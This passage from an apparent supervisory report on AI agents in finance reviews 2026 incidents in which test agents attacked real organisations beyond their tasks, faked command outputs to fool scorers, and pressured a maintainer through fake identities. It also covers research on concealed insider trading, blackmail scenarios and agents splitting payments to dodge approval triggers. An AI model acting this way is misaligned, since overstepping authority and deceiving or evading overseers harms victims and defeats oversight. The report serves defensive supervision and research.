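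The difference still matters for controls because a firm can protect an answer key by locking it away, but an agent trying to find out how its work will be checked will examine the checks. In a bank, it might look for the sampling rules used by the team that reviews refunds.

Many agents recorded that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted the same problem but added that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few held back, including one that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another that vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset through a hijacked account. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, though they did not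 look for one.

The agents collected logins, computing power and access far beyond what any one task needed, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But some of them also agreed to experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents will put their own continuation first. Several had already concluded that they could not pass, though, so they had little to lose.

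Some agents also faked results. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR studied, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another or altered the command's output. All the examples METR found were small trials aimed at the scorer, and METR saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to mislead people.

### How OpenAI found out and what it changed

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data.

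Two days later, shortly after noon, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around the package store. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Nobody had yet connected the activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and passed them on. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store.

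By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since tightened the limits on network access and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a tool to halt every test of a given kind at once.

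OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that the standard instructions and software around its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. OpenAI ran these checks itself, after the event, when it knew what to look for. An alert also did go off on 27 June, and staff investigated it, understood much of what was happening, and let the run continue. The new rule on pausing addresses that failure more directly than better detection would.

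### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into practice targets. Nolan (2026) reports that an outside partner provided the test environment, which was supposed to be isolated. The environment was misconfigured and the models could reach the internet, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor.

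The earliest breach dates from April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began its review and suspended all its cyber tests on 23 July, had identified the three incidents by 24 July and told the victims on 27 July. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three victims had not noticed anything. Anthropic also temporarily halted some training and tightened its security procedures.

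Mexico Business News adds that all three models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. Many of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had recorded that Hugging Face was off limits and carried on anyway. An instruction to leave real companies alone might have deterred some of OpenAI's agents, but would have done little to stop a model that thought a real company was part of the exercise. A network block would have worked in either case, if it held.

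### The UK institute's runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the last week of July. It had set agents a cybersecurity challenge with deliberately few restrictions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, which Out-Law lists among the factors AISI thought might have contributed to the incident.

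AISI ran the challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to an AISI statement that Cyber Daily quotes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

During the tests, agents tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, but a volunteer maintainer normally has to approve them. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how the agents created fake online identities to put pressure on the maintainer. They were targeting the approval step, and the maintainer's role was much like that of a bank overseer who approves an agent's requests. The attempts failed,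 and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

AISI noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began. It opened an investigation within an hour, ended the tests, quarantined the environments and disabled access to the models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had expected some risk, but not behaviour this severe.

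Like the payment agent that drew on the suspense account, these agents had access to far more than their task required, and their instructions did not state a limit that any human tester would have assumed.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Intended task | Excess | Who detected it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package store, June | Break into a practice program through one named flaw | Agents took administrator rights over an internal server | OpenAI's monitoring tool | 1 day to the alert, 9 days until OpenAI took the server offline |
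| Hugging Face, July | The same | About 700 agents joined an attack on another company | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were | 2 days until Hugging Face shut the agents out, 9 days until OpenAI made the connection |
| Anthropic, April to July | Break into practice targets | Models entered the real systems of three organisations | Anthropic, in a review that OpenAI's disclosure prompted | At least 85 days for the earliest breach, then 3 days until the victims heard |
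| AISI, July | Solve a cybersecurity challenge | 19 actions against real people and organisations | AISI, from unusual data transfers | 3 days |

Delays are measured from the first known time an agent exceeded its authority. For Anthropic's earliest breach, the exact day in April is not known. The delays were short mostly where somebody was watching network traffic in real time. Anthropic had complete records of its runs from the start, but nobody noticed the breaches until somebody had a reason to read those records.

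Outsiders played a smaller part in detecting these incidents than the Hugging Face case alone suggests. AISI caught its own agents, and OpenAI's tools raised alerts. But OpenAI might have treated its July alert as an internal problem if Hugging Face had not investigated, and Anthropic might not have searched its records when it did without OpenAI's disclosure. Two of Anthropic's three victims noticed nothing, so supervisors cannot rely on complaints from those affected.

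### How much weight the cases can bear

In every case in the table, the agents were pursuing their assigned task by means that nobody had approved. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed that their test environments were closed. AISI's was open on purpose, so agents can exceed their authority even without a failure of isolation.

All of these were cybersecurity tests in which agents were told to hack with safeguards off, so they are weaker evidence of how an agent with an ordinary task, such as issuing refunds, would behave. But the agents that tried to reach the internet at OpenAI in May did have ordinary tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet, and were missing a file. Those agents were still in training, however, and their attempts did far less damage.

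The cases do not provide a usable failure rate. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure was ten in 122, or about one in 12. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000, no doubt largely because Anthropic counted every run with a possible route to the internet, while AISI counted attempts at a challenge with an open connection. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched. Even if it had, the 700 agents would not count as 700 separate failures, because they recruited one another. The number of uneventful runs is mostly unknown for agents in everyday commercial use.

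Outside scrutiny has also been limited. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact confidential material from their findings. They took no payment, but they had free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and relied on it to read most of the transcripts. They warn that its readings contained mistakes and may have been too charitable. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies will work. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to cover both points after serious incidents, in investigations that could take weeks or months.

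None of these incidents took place inside a financial firm, but the conditions behind them are familiar in finance, above all a goal that an agent cannot reach by permitted means. The payment agent had such a goal, because its backlog included payments that only the compliance team could release.

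## Deciding which agents to allow and what authority to give them

OpenAI's agents and the invented payment agent both did damage through access that their tasks did not need. A firm can remove much of that access before an agent starts work, when nobody has to work out what it has already done. The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its guidance on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists its twelve practices, which are voluntary and which firms can adapt to their size and exposure. The guidance leaves most of the detail to firms, so a supervisor needs questions that bring the detail out. There are five decisions to ask about:

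1. **Which agents exist.** "Which agents ran here yesterday, and how would you have found one that nobody had told you about?"
2. **Whether the task needs an agent.** "What does this agent do that a fixed program could not?"
3. **How autonomous and how consequential it is.** "How much could it lose before somebody stepped in?"
4. **What it may touch.** "What does its login open that its task does not need?"
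5. **What needs approval.** "How could it get the same result without ever asking?"

A firm has to identify its agents before it can grade them. It also needs to know which systems an agent can access before it sets approval limits, because a limit on one payment system achieves little if the agent has a login to another.

### Finding the agents

Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the FSB's June draft, advises financial institutions to keep a central inventory of their AI. To be useful, an agent's entry needs to include its name and purpose, the person responsible for it, the model it runs on, its tools, every system it can log in to, and the actions it may take without asking for approval.

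Inventories tend to miss agents that nobody formally approved. For example, an analyst might connect a general-purpose model to her mailbox and a shared spreadsheet so that it can chase late replies. The agent works under her login, so the bank's systems cannot distinguish its actions from hers. Other agents come with purchased software. If a supplier adds an agent to its complaints package in a routine update, a bank that approved the package two years ago now has an unapproved agent reading customer files.

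A questionnaire to department heads will probably miss both. Invoices from model providers, network traffic to their servers and lists of the keys programs use to log in are better evidence, because they aren't prepared for the supervisor. A supervisor can pick a month of that traffic and ask the firm to match each connection to an entry in the inventory. The share the firm can't match is a rough measure of what the inventory is missing. This method does not work well for bought software, since the supplier may run the model on its own machines and the firm sees only an ordinary connection to the supplier. For such software, the firm needs a contract that requires the supplier to notify it before switching an agent on.

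The FSB's June draft allowed smaller and less complex institutions to apply only the practices relevant to them. That is sensible for most of the practices but less so for the inventory, because a small firm that buys nearly all its software may have chosen a smaller share of its agents than a global bank has.

### Whether a simpler system would do

Under the June draft, firms should carefully assess where they could use "traditional" AI instead of agentic AI, according to FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment*. Traditional AI here means models that learn from data to predict or classify, such as one that scores how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. Often an ordinary program without AI would be enough for the task.

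In the backlog of 600 failed payments, 380 had only timed out. A short program can resend those and will never search for a faster login. The 30 payments stopped by sanctions screening only need forwarding to the compliance team. For the remaining 190, less than a third of the total, somebody has to write to customers and interpret their replies. A language model is useful for that, but it can read the replies without permission to send money.

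If the bank split the work this way, the program would never have detected the hourly fault that the agent found at one receiving bank. But once the fault is known, a program can follow the rule "send at twenty past". A bank can therefore let an agent study the queue and propose rules, and have a person approve them before a program carries them out. The large bank in the FSB draft already handles its fraud rules like this. This adds some delay, which is small for a problem that recurs daily but may be too long for one that comes up once.

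InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB's final guidance recommends choosing the more explainable AI system where appropriate and feasible, or else using compensating controls. PYMNTS notes that the FSB lists reduced competitiveness among the risks of not adopting AI. That risk is a reason for a firm to use AI somewhere, but it does not show that a particular job needs an agent, even if all the firm's competitors use them.

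### Grading autonomy and consequence

Researchers have proposed several ways to grade AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, grades an agent by the role that remains for its user. At the lowest of its five levels, the user is an operator, who directs the work while the agent helps on request. At the second, the user is a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent. Next comes a consultant, who lets the agent lead and supplies knowledge or preferences when it asks, and then an approver, who hears from the agent only at risky or pre-agreed points. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can watch and stop the agent but otherwise takes no part. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the model is, so a bank can run a very strong model at a low level of autonomy.

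*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, profiles agents on four dimensions instead of giving them a single rank. The dimensions are autonomy, efficacy (how far the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity (how intricate a goal it can break down and pursue) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle).

Three hypothetical agents show the difference. A research assistant reads company filings and news, asks an analyst which leads to follow, and drafts a note. A payments agent pays suppliers' invoices and asks for approval above $10,000. A trading agent buys and sells within a mandate while a trader watches and can halt it. The grades below are rough judgements that reduce both schemes to one word per cell.

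| Agent | User's role | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | Consultant | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Payments agent | Approver | High | High | Low | Low |
| Trading agent | Observer | Very high | High | High | Low |

Both schemes put the trading agent at the top for autonomy. They give different results if the bank lets the research assistant run overnight and write its notes unprompted. The analyst is then an observer, like the trader, even though the worst likely result is a poor note. The four-part profile still separates the two agents because the assistant's efficacy remains low. However, a firm with 300 agents cannot easily sort 300 profiles, because the profile doesn't show whether high generality with low efficacy needs more control than the reverse.

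The five roles are easier to check. A supervisor can ask how often the approver refused a request last month. An approver who never looks at the requests is in practice an observer, regardless of the firm's policy.

Neither scheme measures money or whether anyone can undo an action, which a financial supervisor cares about most. A simple estimate fills part of the gap:

Largest loss before anyone steps in = actions per hour × largest amount per action × hours until somebody notices and stops the agent

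If the payments agent makes 100 payments an hour of up to $10,000 each without approval, and the bank would need two hours to notice and stop a fault, the agent could send up to $2 million before it is stopped. Stopping it within half an hour would cut that to $500,000. Slowing it to 20 payments an hour would cut the original figure to $400,000 without better monitoring. The money lost would be lower than these limits, since most payments are smaller and the bank may recall some. The limits also leave out the harm from stolen data and to customers who miss their rent. The trading agent's loss depends on how prices move as well as on what it buys, so limiting that loss requires a limit on the size of its positions.

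An agent's grade can go out of date. The final guidance, as quoted by PYMNTS, calls for assessment of each use "at inception and thereafter". An agent should be reassessed whenever it gets a new tool, a new model or changed instructions. Connecting the payment agent to the instant route did not change its user's role, and a yearly review could have caught the connection up to twelve months late.

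### What an agent may touch

Each agent needs its own identifier and login. In the payments example, the burst of activity under the maintenance account was hard to interpret because people and programs shared that account. If an agent uses an employee's login, the bank can't withdraw the agent's access without locking out the employee, and its records will show the agent's actions under the employee's name. The FSB's June draft suggested adapting staff controls to agents as "synthetic employees", according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The FSB has since dropped the phrase.

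An agent's login should give access only to what its task requires, and only for as long as the task takes. Security staff call this least privilege. They have applied it to people for decades with mixed success, because granting extra permissions saves someone from having to ask for them later. Excess access is riskier with agents, because an agent that meets an obstacle may, within a minute, try everything it can open, whereas a clerk with access to the file of customers' home addresses may go years without looking at it.

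According to the fullest account of the final guidance on this point, ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* (2026), banks will sometimes also need to prohibit agents from certain actions, such as those that exceed the bank's risk appetite. The guidance recommends that banks train and deploy agents in secure environments, such as ones cut off from the network and holding only data and tools that staff have loaded beforehand. Where that is impossible, banks should limit an agent's contact with systems, networks and other agents.

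Prohibitions cover only what somebody thought to forbid, as the backlog example showed. For irreversible actions, a list of permitted actions is therefore safer, because the software refuses everything else. For reading and drafting, a short list of prohibitions may be enough, because a firm that had to approve each search in advance would get little use from the agent. In both cases the restriction belongs in the surrounding software, because people can persuade an agent to ignore its instructions. DIGIT reports that a life insurer described in the final guidance found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

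Isolation can also fail, as it did through OpenAI's shared package store. A supervisor told that an agent is isolated should ask for a list of everything the agent shares with other systems, including routine things such as software updates, printers and shared folders.

Permissions become harder to track when an agent can launch other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its job. If the payments agent launches a sub-agent to write to suppliers, that sub-agent needs access to e-mail but not to payments. The basic rule is that a sub-agent may have some of its parent's permissions but none that the parent lacks. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to open a file could launch one that is.

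That rule is not enough for limits on amounts, such as spending. Suppose the parent may spend $50,000 a day and launches five sub-agents that each inherit the limit. Together the sub-agents can spend $250,000 a day without any of them exceeding its authority, or $300,000 if the parent spends its own allowance too. The software has to divide the $50,000 among them or draw all their spending from one shared total. The same applies to limits on the number of messages sent or records read. It also makes sense for a sub-agent's login to expire when its parent finishes, because otherwise the inventory gradually fills with agents that nobody remembers starting.

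Dividing work among sub-agents can also undermine banks' long-standing practice of having one employee enter a payment and another release it. If one agent launches both the sub-agent that prepares a payment and the one that checks it, both steps depend on the parent agent's judgement. Text from a fraudster that misleads the parent may well mislead both sub-agents.

### Which actions need approval

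CNA reports that the October guidance calls for clear, risk-based triggers that require an agent to seek a person's approval. InfoCom adds that each institution is to define these triggers based on the risks of the use. The June draft gave the example of a financial transaction above a set threshold. Most firms will probably start there because amounts are easy to check. Other reasonable triggers include a payee the bank has never paid, changed account details, any irreversible step, and a request for more access.

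Each approval trigger creates work for staff, and a bank can calculate how much before launch. If its agent makes 20,000 payments a day and 2% need approval, staff must review 400 payments. At three minutes each, that takes 20 staff-hours. If one person can review carefully for five hours a day, the bank needs four reviewers. Approving every payment would take 1,000 staff-hours a day and 200 people, who would be doing most of the work the bank bought the agent to do.

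The problem is worse than the daily average suggests because payments bunch up before the cut-off time. If half of the 400 requests arrive in the last two hours, checking them takes ten staff-hours, but the four overseers have only eight between them. They must either let some payments miss the deadline or spend 2.4 minutes on each instead of three. If one overseer is off sick, that falls to 1.8 minutes. Overseers end up checking less carefully without anyone deciding they should, and a supervisor who looks at the approval timestamps will see this happen every afternoon.

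The value of those 20 hours also depends on how many wrong payments the overseers stop. Suppose that 20 of the day's 20,000 payments are wrong and that the triggers send half of them to an overseer. The overseers then see ten wrong payments among 400. If they spot seven, they have spent nearly three hours for each payment stopped, and 13 wrong payments have still gone out. That may be worthwhile if the seven are large. More overseers would not catch the ten payments that never met a trigger, so improving the triggers might help more than hiring.

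An agent may size its payments to avoid the trigger. If it must ask before paying $10,000 or more and a supplier is owed $45,000, it can send five payments of $9,000. Each is below the trigger, so no overseer sees the $45,000 total. The refund agent did the same. Banks know this pattern from customers who split cash deposits to stay under a reporting threshold, which American law calls structuring and treats as a crime. An agent can do it without criminal intent. If the bank scores the agent on invoices settled by five o'clock and approval takes until six, splitting the payment improves its score.

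The remedy is to limit the total paid. If approval is required once payments to one payee total $10,000 within any 24 hours, a first payment of $9,000 goes through, but a second is held because it would bring the total to $18,000. The 24 hours should be a rolling window. If the total reset at midnight, the agent could send $9,000 at 11:50 p.m. and another $9,000 at 12:10 a.m. without approval.

The bank also has to total payments by the purpose of the money, such as the invoice, the customer or the person who finally benefits, and include what sub-agents pay. A total per payee would miss five payments to five accounts that belong to the same supplier, and in a total for the whole agent, $45,000 would be hard to notice among nearly 20,000 legitimate payments. Totalling by purpose takes better data than many payment systems hold.

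Cumulative limits will also stop legitimate payments, since some suppliers do send five invoices for $9,000 each. If the new rule raises the share of payments that need approval from 2% to 3%, the overseers' work goes from 20 hours to 30, and the afternoon queue grows by half. If a bank tightens its triggers without adding staff, its overseers may have more payments to approve and check each one less carefully.

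### Approval, exceptions and mandates

People can approve each action, step in when something looks wrong, or control the agent's overall mandate, meaning its goal, budget and permitted tools. The final guidance uses slightly different categories, and ABC Color describes four. In the first, people approve every decision, for example on a medical insurance claim. In the second, they monitor the system and respond to its alerts. In the third, they intervene only when they distrust a result. In the fourth, which applies to AI that can act by itself, a person remains in command through high-level oversight.

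Requiring a person to approve every action gives them the chance to stop a harm before it happens, which neither of the other approaches guarantees. It works when there are few decisions and the reviewer has the facts. It is poor at detecting a bad strategy, because the reviewer sees one step at a time. Someone reviewing the five $9,000 payments separately, on a screen that showed no history, might have approved them all.

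Intervention by exception takes far less work, but its effectiveness depends entirely on what triggers it. If the agent has to signal its own doubt, a confident mistake goes through. The payment agent that misread one rule about account details would have signalled no doubt in any of the 120 cases. An alert from separate software is better, but somebody still has to act on it. OpenAI's tool raised an alert in June, and on-call staff let the run continue.

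Control of the mandate suits work that is too fast or too plentiful for either of those forms. The overseer sets the agent's purpose and spending limit, then reviews the results. Because an agent can do a great deal of harm between reviews, this form is only as safe as the limits in the software. Somebody must also notice when results are too good, such as a complaints queue that is always empty by six o'clock.

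Another weakness of approval is that people stop checking what they approve. Much of the evidence comes from medicine. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed research on software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. They were often right to, since many warnings did not matter for the patient. But overriding unimportant warnings becomes a habit, and a bank's overseers will likewise get used to approving payments without checking them if the bank's triggers mostly catch harmless ones.

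Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested over-reliance more directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%. The study was small, and payments oversight differs from radiology. A payments overseer can often look up the correct answer, which a radiologist cannot. But the radiologists knew they were taking part in an experiment and did not have 200 requests to clear before a cut-off, so overseers may check less carefully than they did.

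There is less evidence about agents themselves. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Newer users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance towards stepping in when something goes wrong, which is not the same as carelessness. Programmers can usually undo a bad change, but people overseeing agents at a bank may make the same shift with payments they cannot undo.

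Under the final guidance, people who oversee AI should have the ability, authority and incentives to intervene, and banks should prevent over-reliance on AI, according to ABC Color. Firms probably neglect the incentives most. Customers complain within the hour when an overseer delays a good payment, but the overseer may never find out about a bad payment they approved. Firms can offset this by not counting how many requests each overseer clears.

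A high approval rate is, by itself, little evidence that overseers are checking an agent's requests. If the agent is right 99% of the time, an attentive overseer will approve about 99% of its requests, nearly the same share as one who approves everything without reading it. To tell them apart, a bank can add requests it knows are bad to the queue and use software to block the payment if an overseer approves one. Adding four a day among 400 requests would give about 100 tests in 25 working days. If overseers stopped 60 of those, the bank could estimate that they catch between 50% and 70% of bad requests. A supervisor could learn more about whether human approval is working from this estimate than from most other figures, and a firm that claims to rely on approval ought to have it.

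### How far approval can go

The calculation that a single payments agent would need 200 overseers fits Breeden's view that approving every action is unrealistic. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reads the June draft as accepting that people cannot continuously monitor each decision once agents multiply, and as pointing firms to AI that monitors other AI as a supplement. CNA reports that the final guidance still calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses.

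For many agents there is no contradiction. A bank can let 98% of payments through without review and have staff check the rest, which is roughly what the FSB means by a trigger. The difficulty is with agents that are both high-risk and fast. The trading agent may place thousands of orders a day, each of which may look harmless on its own. Slowing it down until a trader could approve each order would make it useless for most trading. A second AI system can check orders quickly enough, but if it runs on the same model, it may make the same mistakes.

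To oversee such an agent more intensively, the firm can require approval for each change to the mandate, have people review complete sequences of trades instead of clicking to approve more single orders, and set position limits low enough that the bank could absorb the loss from a bad hour of trading. The position limit matters most because it holds even when nobody is paying attention. If the firm can neither staff the approvals nor undo the agent's actions, and will not accept a smaller limit, the supervisor has good grounds to object to the agent having that authority at all. The firm could still let the agent propose trades for a person to place, though this would be slower.

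## Testing an agent before it has real authority

A position limit caps what a trading agent can lose in a bad hour, but the firm also needs to know how often bad hours will happen. It can learn part of this before launch by testing the agent where mistakes cause no losses. The ninth practice in the Financial Stability Board's June draft covers such testing, in proportion to the importance and risk of each use of AI. An ordinary software test would check whether the agent finishes its job. The hypothetical payment agent would have passed, since its queue was empty by five o'clock. A more useful test shows what an agent does when the permitted way to reach its goal is slow or blocked.

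### What a test has to vary

The payment agent has no reason to look for another route on a quiet day, when the rules are clear and there are no obstacles. The bank can test whether it would look for one in other circumstances by changing five conditions and keeping an unchanged version of each for comparison.

| Condition | Comparison version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to succeed | No deadline | The bank will replace the agent if any payment is open at 5 pm |
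| Conflict between target and rule | Stopped payments don't count towards the target | They do count, and the compliance team isn't answering |
| Tempting shortcut | No spare login | A login for the maintenance account lies in a shared folder |
| Missing instruction | The rules put the suspense account off limits | The rules don't mention it |
| Other agents | The agent works alone | Another agent writes that the maintenance login works well |

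A test result is hard to use without similar runs in which the agent doesn't face replacement. Suppose the agent takes the maintenance login in 15% of the runs in which it does. Without the other runs, the bank can't tell whether the threat of replacement contributed to that behavior.

The five conditions make 32 combinations. If software sets each condition at random, 640 runs will include about 320 with the threat and 320 without, and the same runs can be compared in the same way for each of the other four conditions. Changing one condition at a time would take 1,920 runs to get groups of that size, and would miss combined effects, such as an agent that ignores the login only when it is short of time.

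Missing instructions are the hardest to test for, because the tester has to notice what nobody wrote down. In the AISI exercise that went wrong in July, the instructions listed several systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI, but didn't cover the open internet. A bank could ask the clerks who do a job by hand what they would never do, then check whether the agent's instructions cover those things.

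Red-teamers try to make an agent fail, so they plant logins, forge e-mails and add pressure until it does. This finds weaknesses that the bank can fix. But their success rate does not estimate how often the agent will fail at work, because they choose the attempts they think will succeed. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of AISI's team, also distinguishes red-teaming from research that tests theories of why models misbehave.

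### The insider tip and the blackmail e-mail

In the best-known experiment in finance, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn gave a language model a simulated share portfolio to manage. A manager told the model that the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter. Another employee then passed on an inside tip that would make one trade very profitable (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, *Lessons from a Chimp*, 2025). When the model later reported to the manager, it sometimes hid the reason for its trade, and its written reasoning showed that it was doing so on purpose.

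In *AI and financial stability*, slides for a banking supervision conference, Danielsson (2025) uses the experiment to argue that nobody knows how to give AI the right incentives, since the threat of prison or a lost bonus does not deter it. Scheurer and his co-authors, however, had studied a single example, which they called "an existence proof", and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice. A supervisor can cite the experiment as evidence that a model can trade on a tip and conceal it, but not as evidence of how often a bank's agent would do so.

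Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, raised similar questions. In its most famous scenario, a model working inside a fictional company was due to be replaced. It learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and used this to blackmail him.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, think that researchers have read too much into such results. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported that the apes were producing remarkable sentences, until Herb Terrace, who ran one of the studies, recorded every exchange with his chimp and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues argue that too many studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, rely on striking anecdotes, lack a comparison condition,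 or never define what would count as evidence.

The blackmail scenario is one of their main examples. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result shows that the model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would in a less contrived setting. They also object to inferring intentions from how a model responds to conflicting instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between the two. Nobody would consider that dangerous, but a menacing cover story can make the same wavering look like resistance to shutdown.

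### An experiment with proper comparisons

Other researchers at AISI took up the criticism in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). They built 11 office settings, some adapted from Anthropic's study. In one, an assistant that ranks messages for a chief executive could bury a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The team varied 12 conditions independently and collected 628,653 runs across 23 models.

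Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they adjusted the settings until some appeared. This method can produce misleading results. Suppose a researcher keeps rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat never mattered, because the researcher picked a version in which the count happened to be high. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each rewrite on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions.

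In AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, two of the conditions that might give a model a reason to misbehave stood out: giving it a goal of its own, and having the people in the scenario want something different. Each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 2% to about 3%, or a rate of 50% to 60%. Where either condition had a clear effect on a model, it increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Explicit instructions to consult a person, or not to act in ways people would disapprove of, reduced misbehaviour to a similar degree.

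The hint that a person would review the model's actions had a weaker and less consistent effect. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything also made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not carefully calculating the consequences. But the researchers warn that they may have made this detail too subtle for the models to notice.

The study includes the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, and a conflict of goals still affected the models' behaviour. But part of their critique still applies, because the misbehaviour appeared only after the researchers set out to find it, and some of it had innocent explanations. In a scenario about buying computer chips, for example, recent Claude models often failed to send an urgent e-mail because they stopped to ask the user for clarification.

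Evidence from everyday use also makes it hard to argue that AI systems scheme only in contrived settings. *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports on a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The study examined more than 18,000 conversations with AI systems that users had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified nearly 700 incidents of scheming, including kinds previously reported only in experiments. The study is little help in estimating how often scheming occurs, because people share the conversations that surprise them, and nobody knows how many uneventful ones go unshared.

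The remedy depends on why the agent broke the rule, though the bank doesn't have to settle whether it "meant" to, since the money goes missing either way. If the agent stops using the suspense account once the rules mention it, the rules were probably unclear and adding a sentence will fix them. If it keeps using the account whenever its target conflicts with the rule, the bank needs to block this in the software.

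### Pressure over many rounds

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested economic pressure more directly. Its agents earned points over many rounds by choosing internet memes to post. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or presented an invented claim about a public figure as fact, and the instructions warned that moderators might remove these. In the high-pressure version, an agent that missed its financial target would drop out of the game.

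All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 19.3). OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61%. These figures are consistent with 9 and 14 choices out of 23, so the average across models is more reliable than any single model's result. The rule about dropping out had more effect than the reward or threatening language.

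The agents changed strategy from the first round rather than gradually as losses mounted. Most also became less open about what they were doing. When GPT-5.1 chose a harmful meme, it mentioned a harm or risk every time without pressure, but in 43% of cases with pressure. A bank that tests its agent without a demanding target and reads its reasoning for signs of trouble could therefore overestimate both how well the agent will behave and how easily an overseer will notice when it doesn't.

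The direction of the change under pressure is more useful to a bank than its size, because posting memes is very different from making payments. The experiment was also designed so that harmful memes often earned the highest reward, although the agents did not know this, and even without pressure the models chose them between 26% and 79% of the time.

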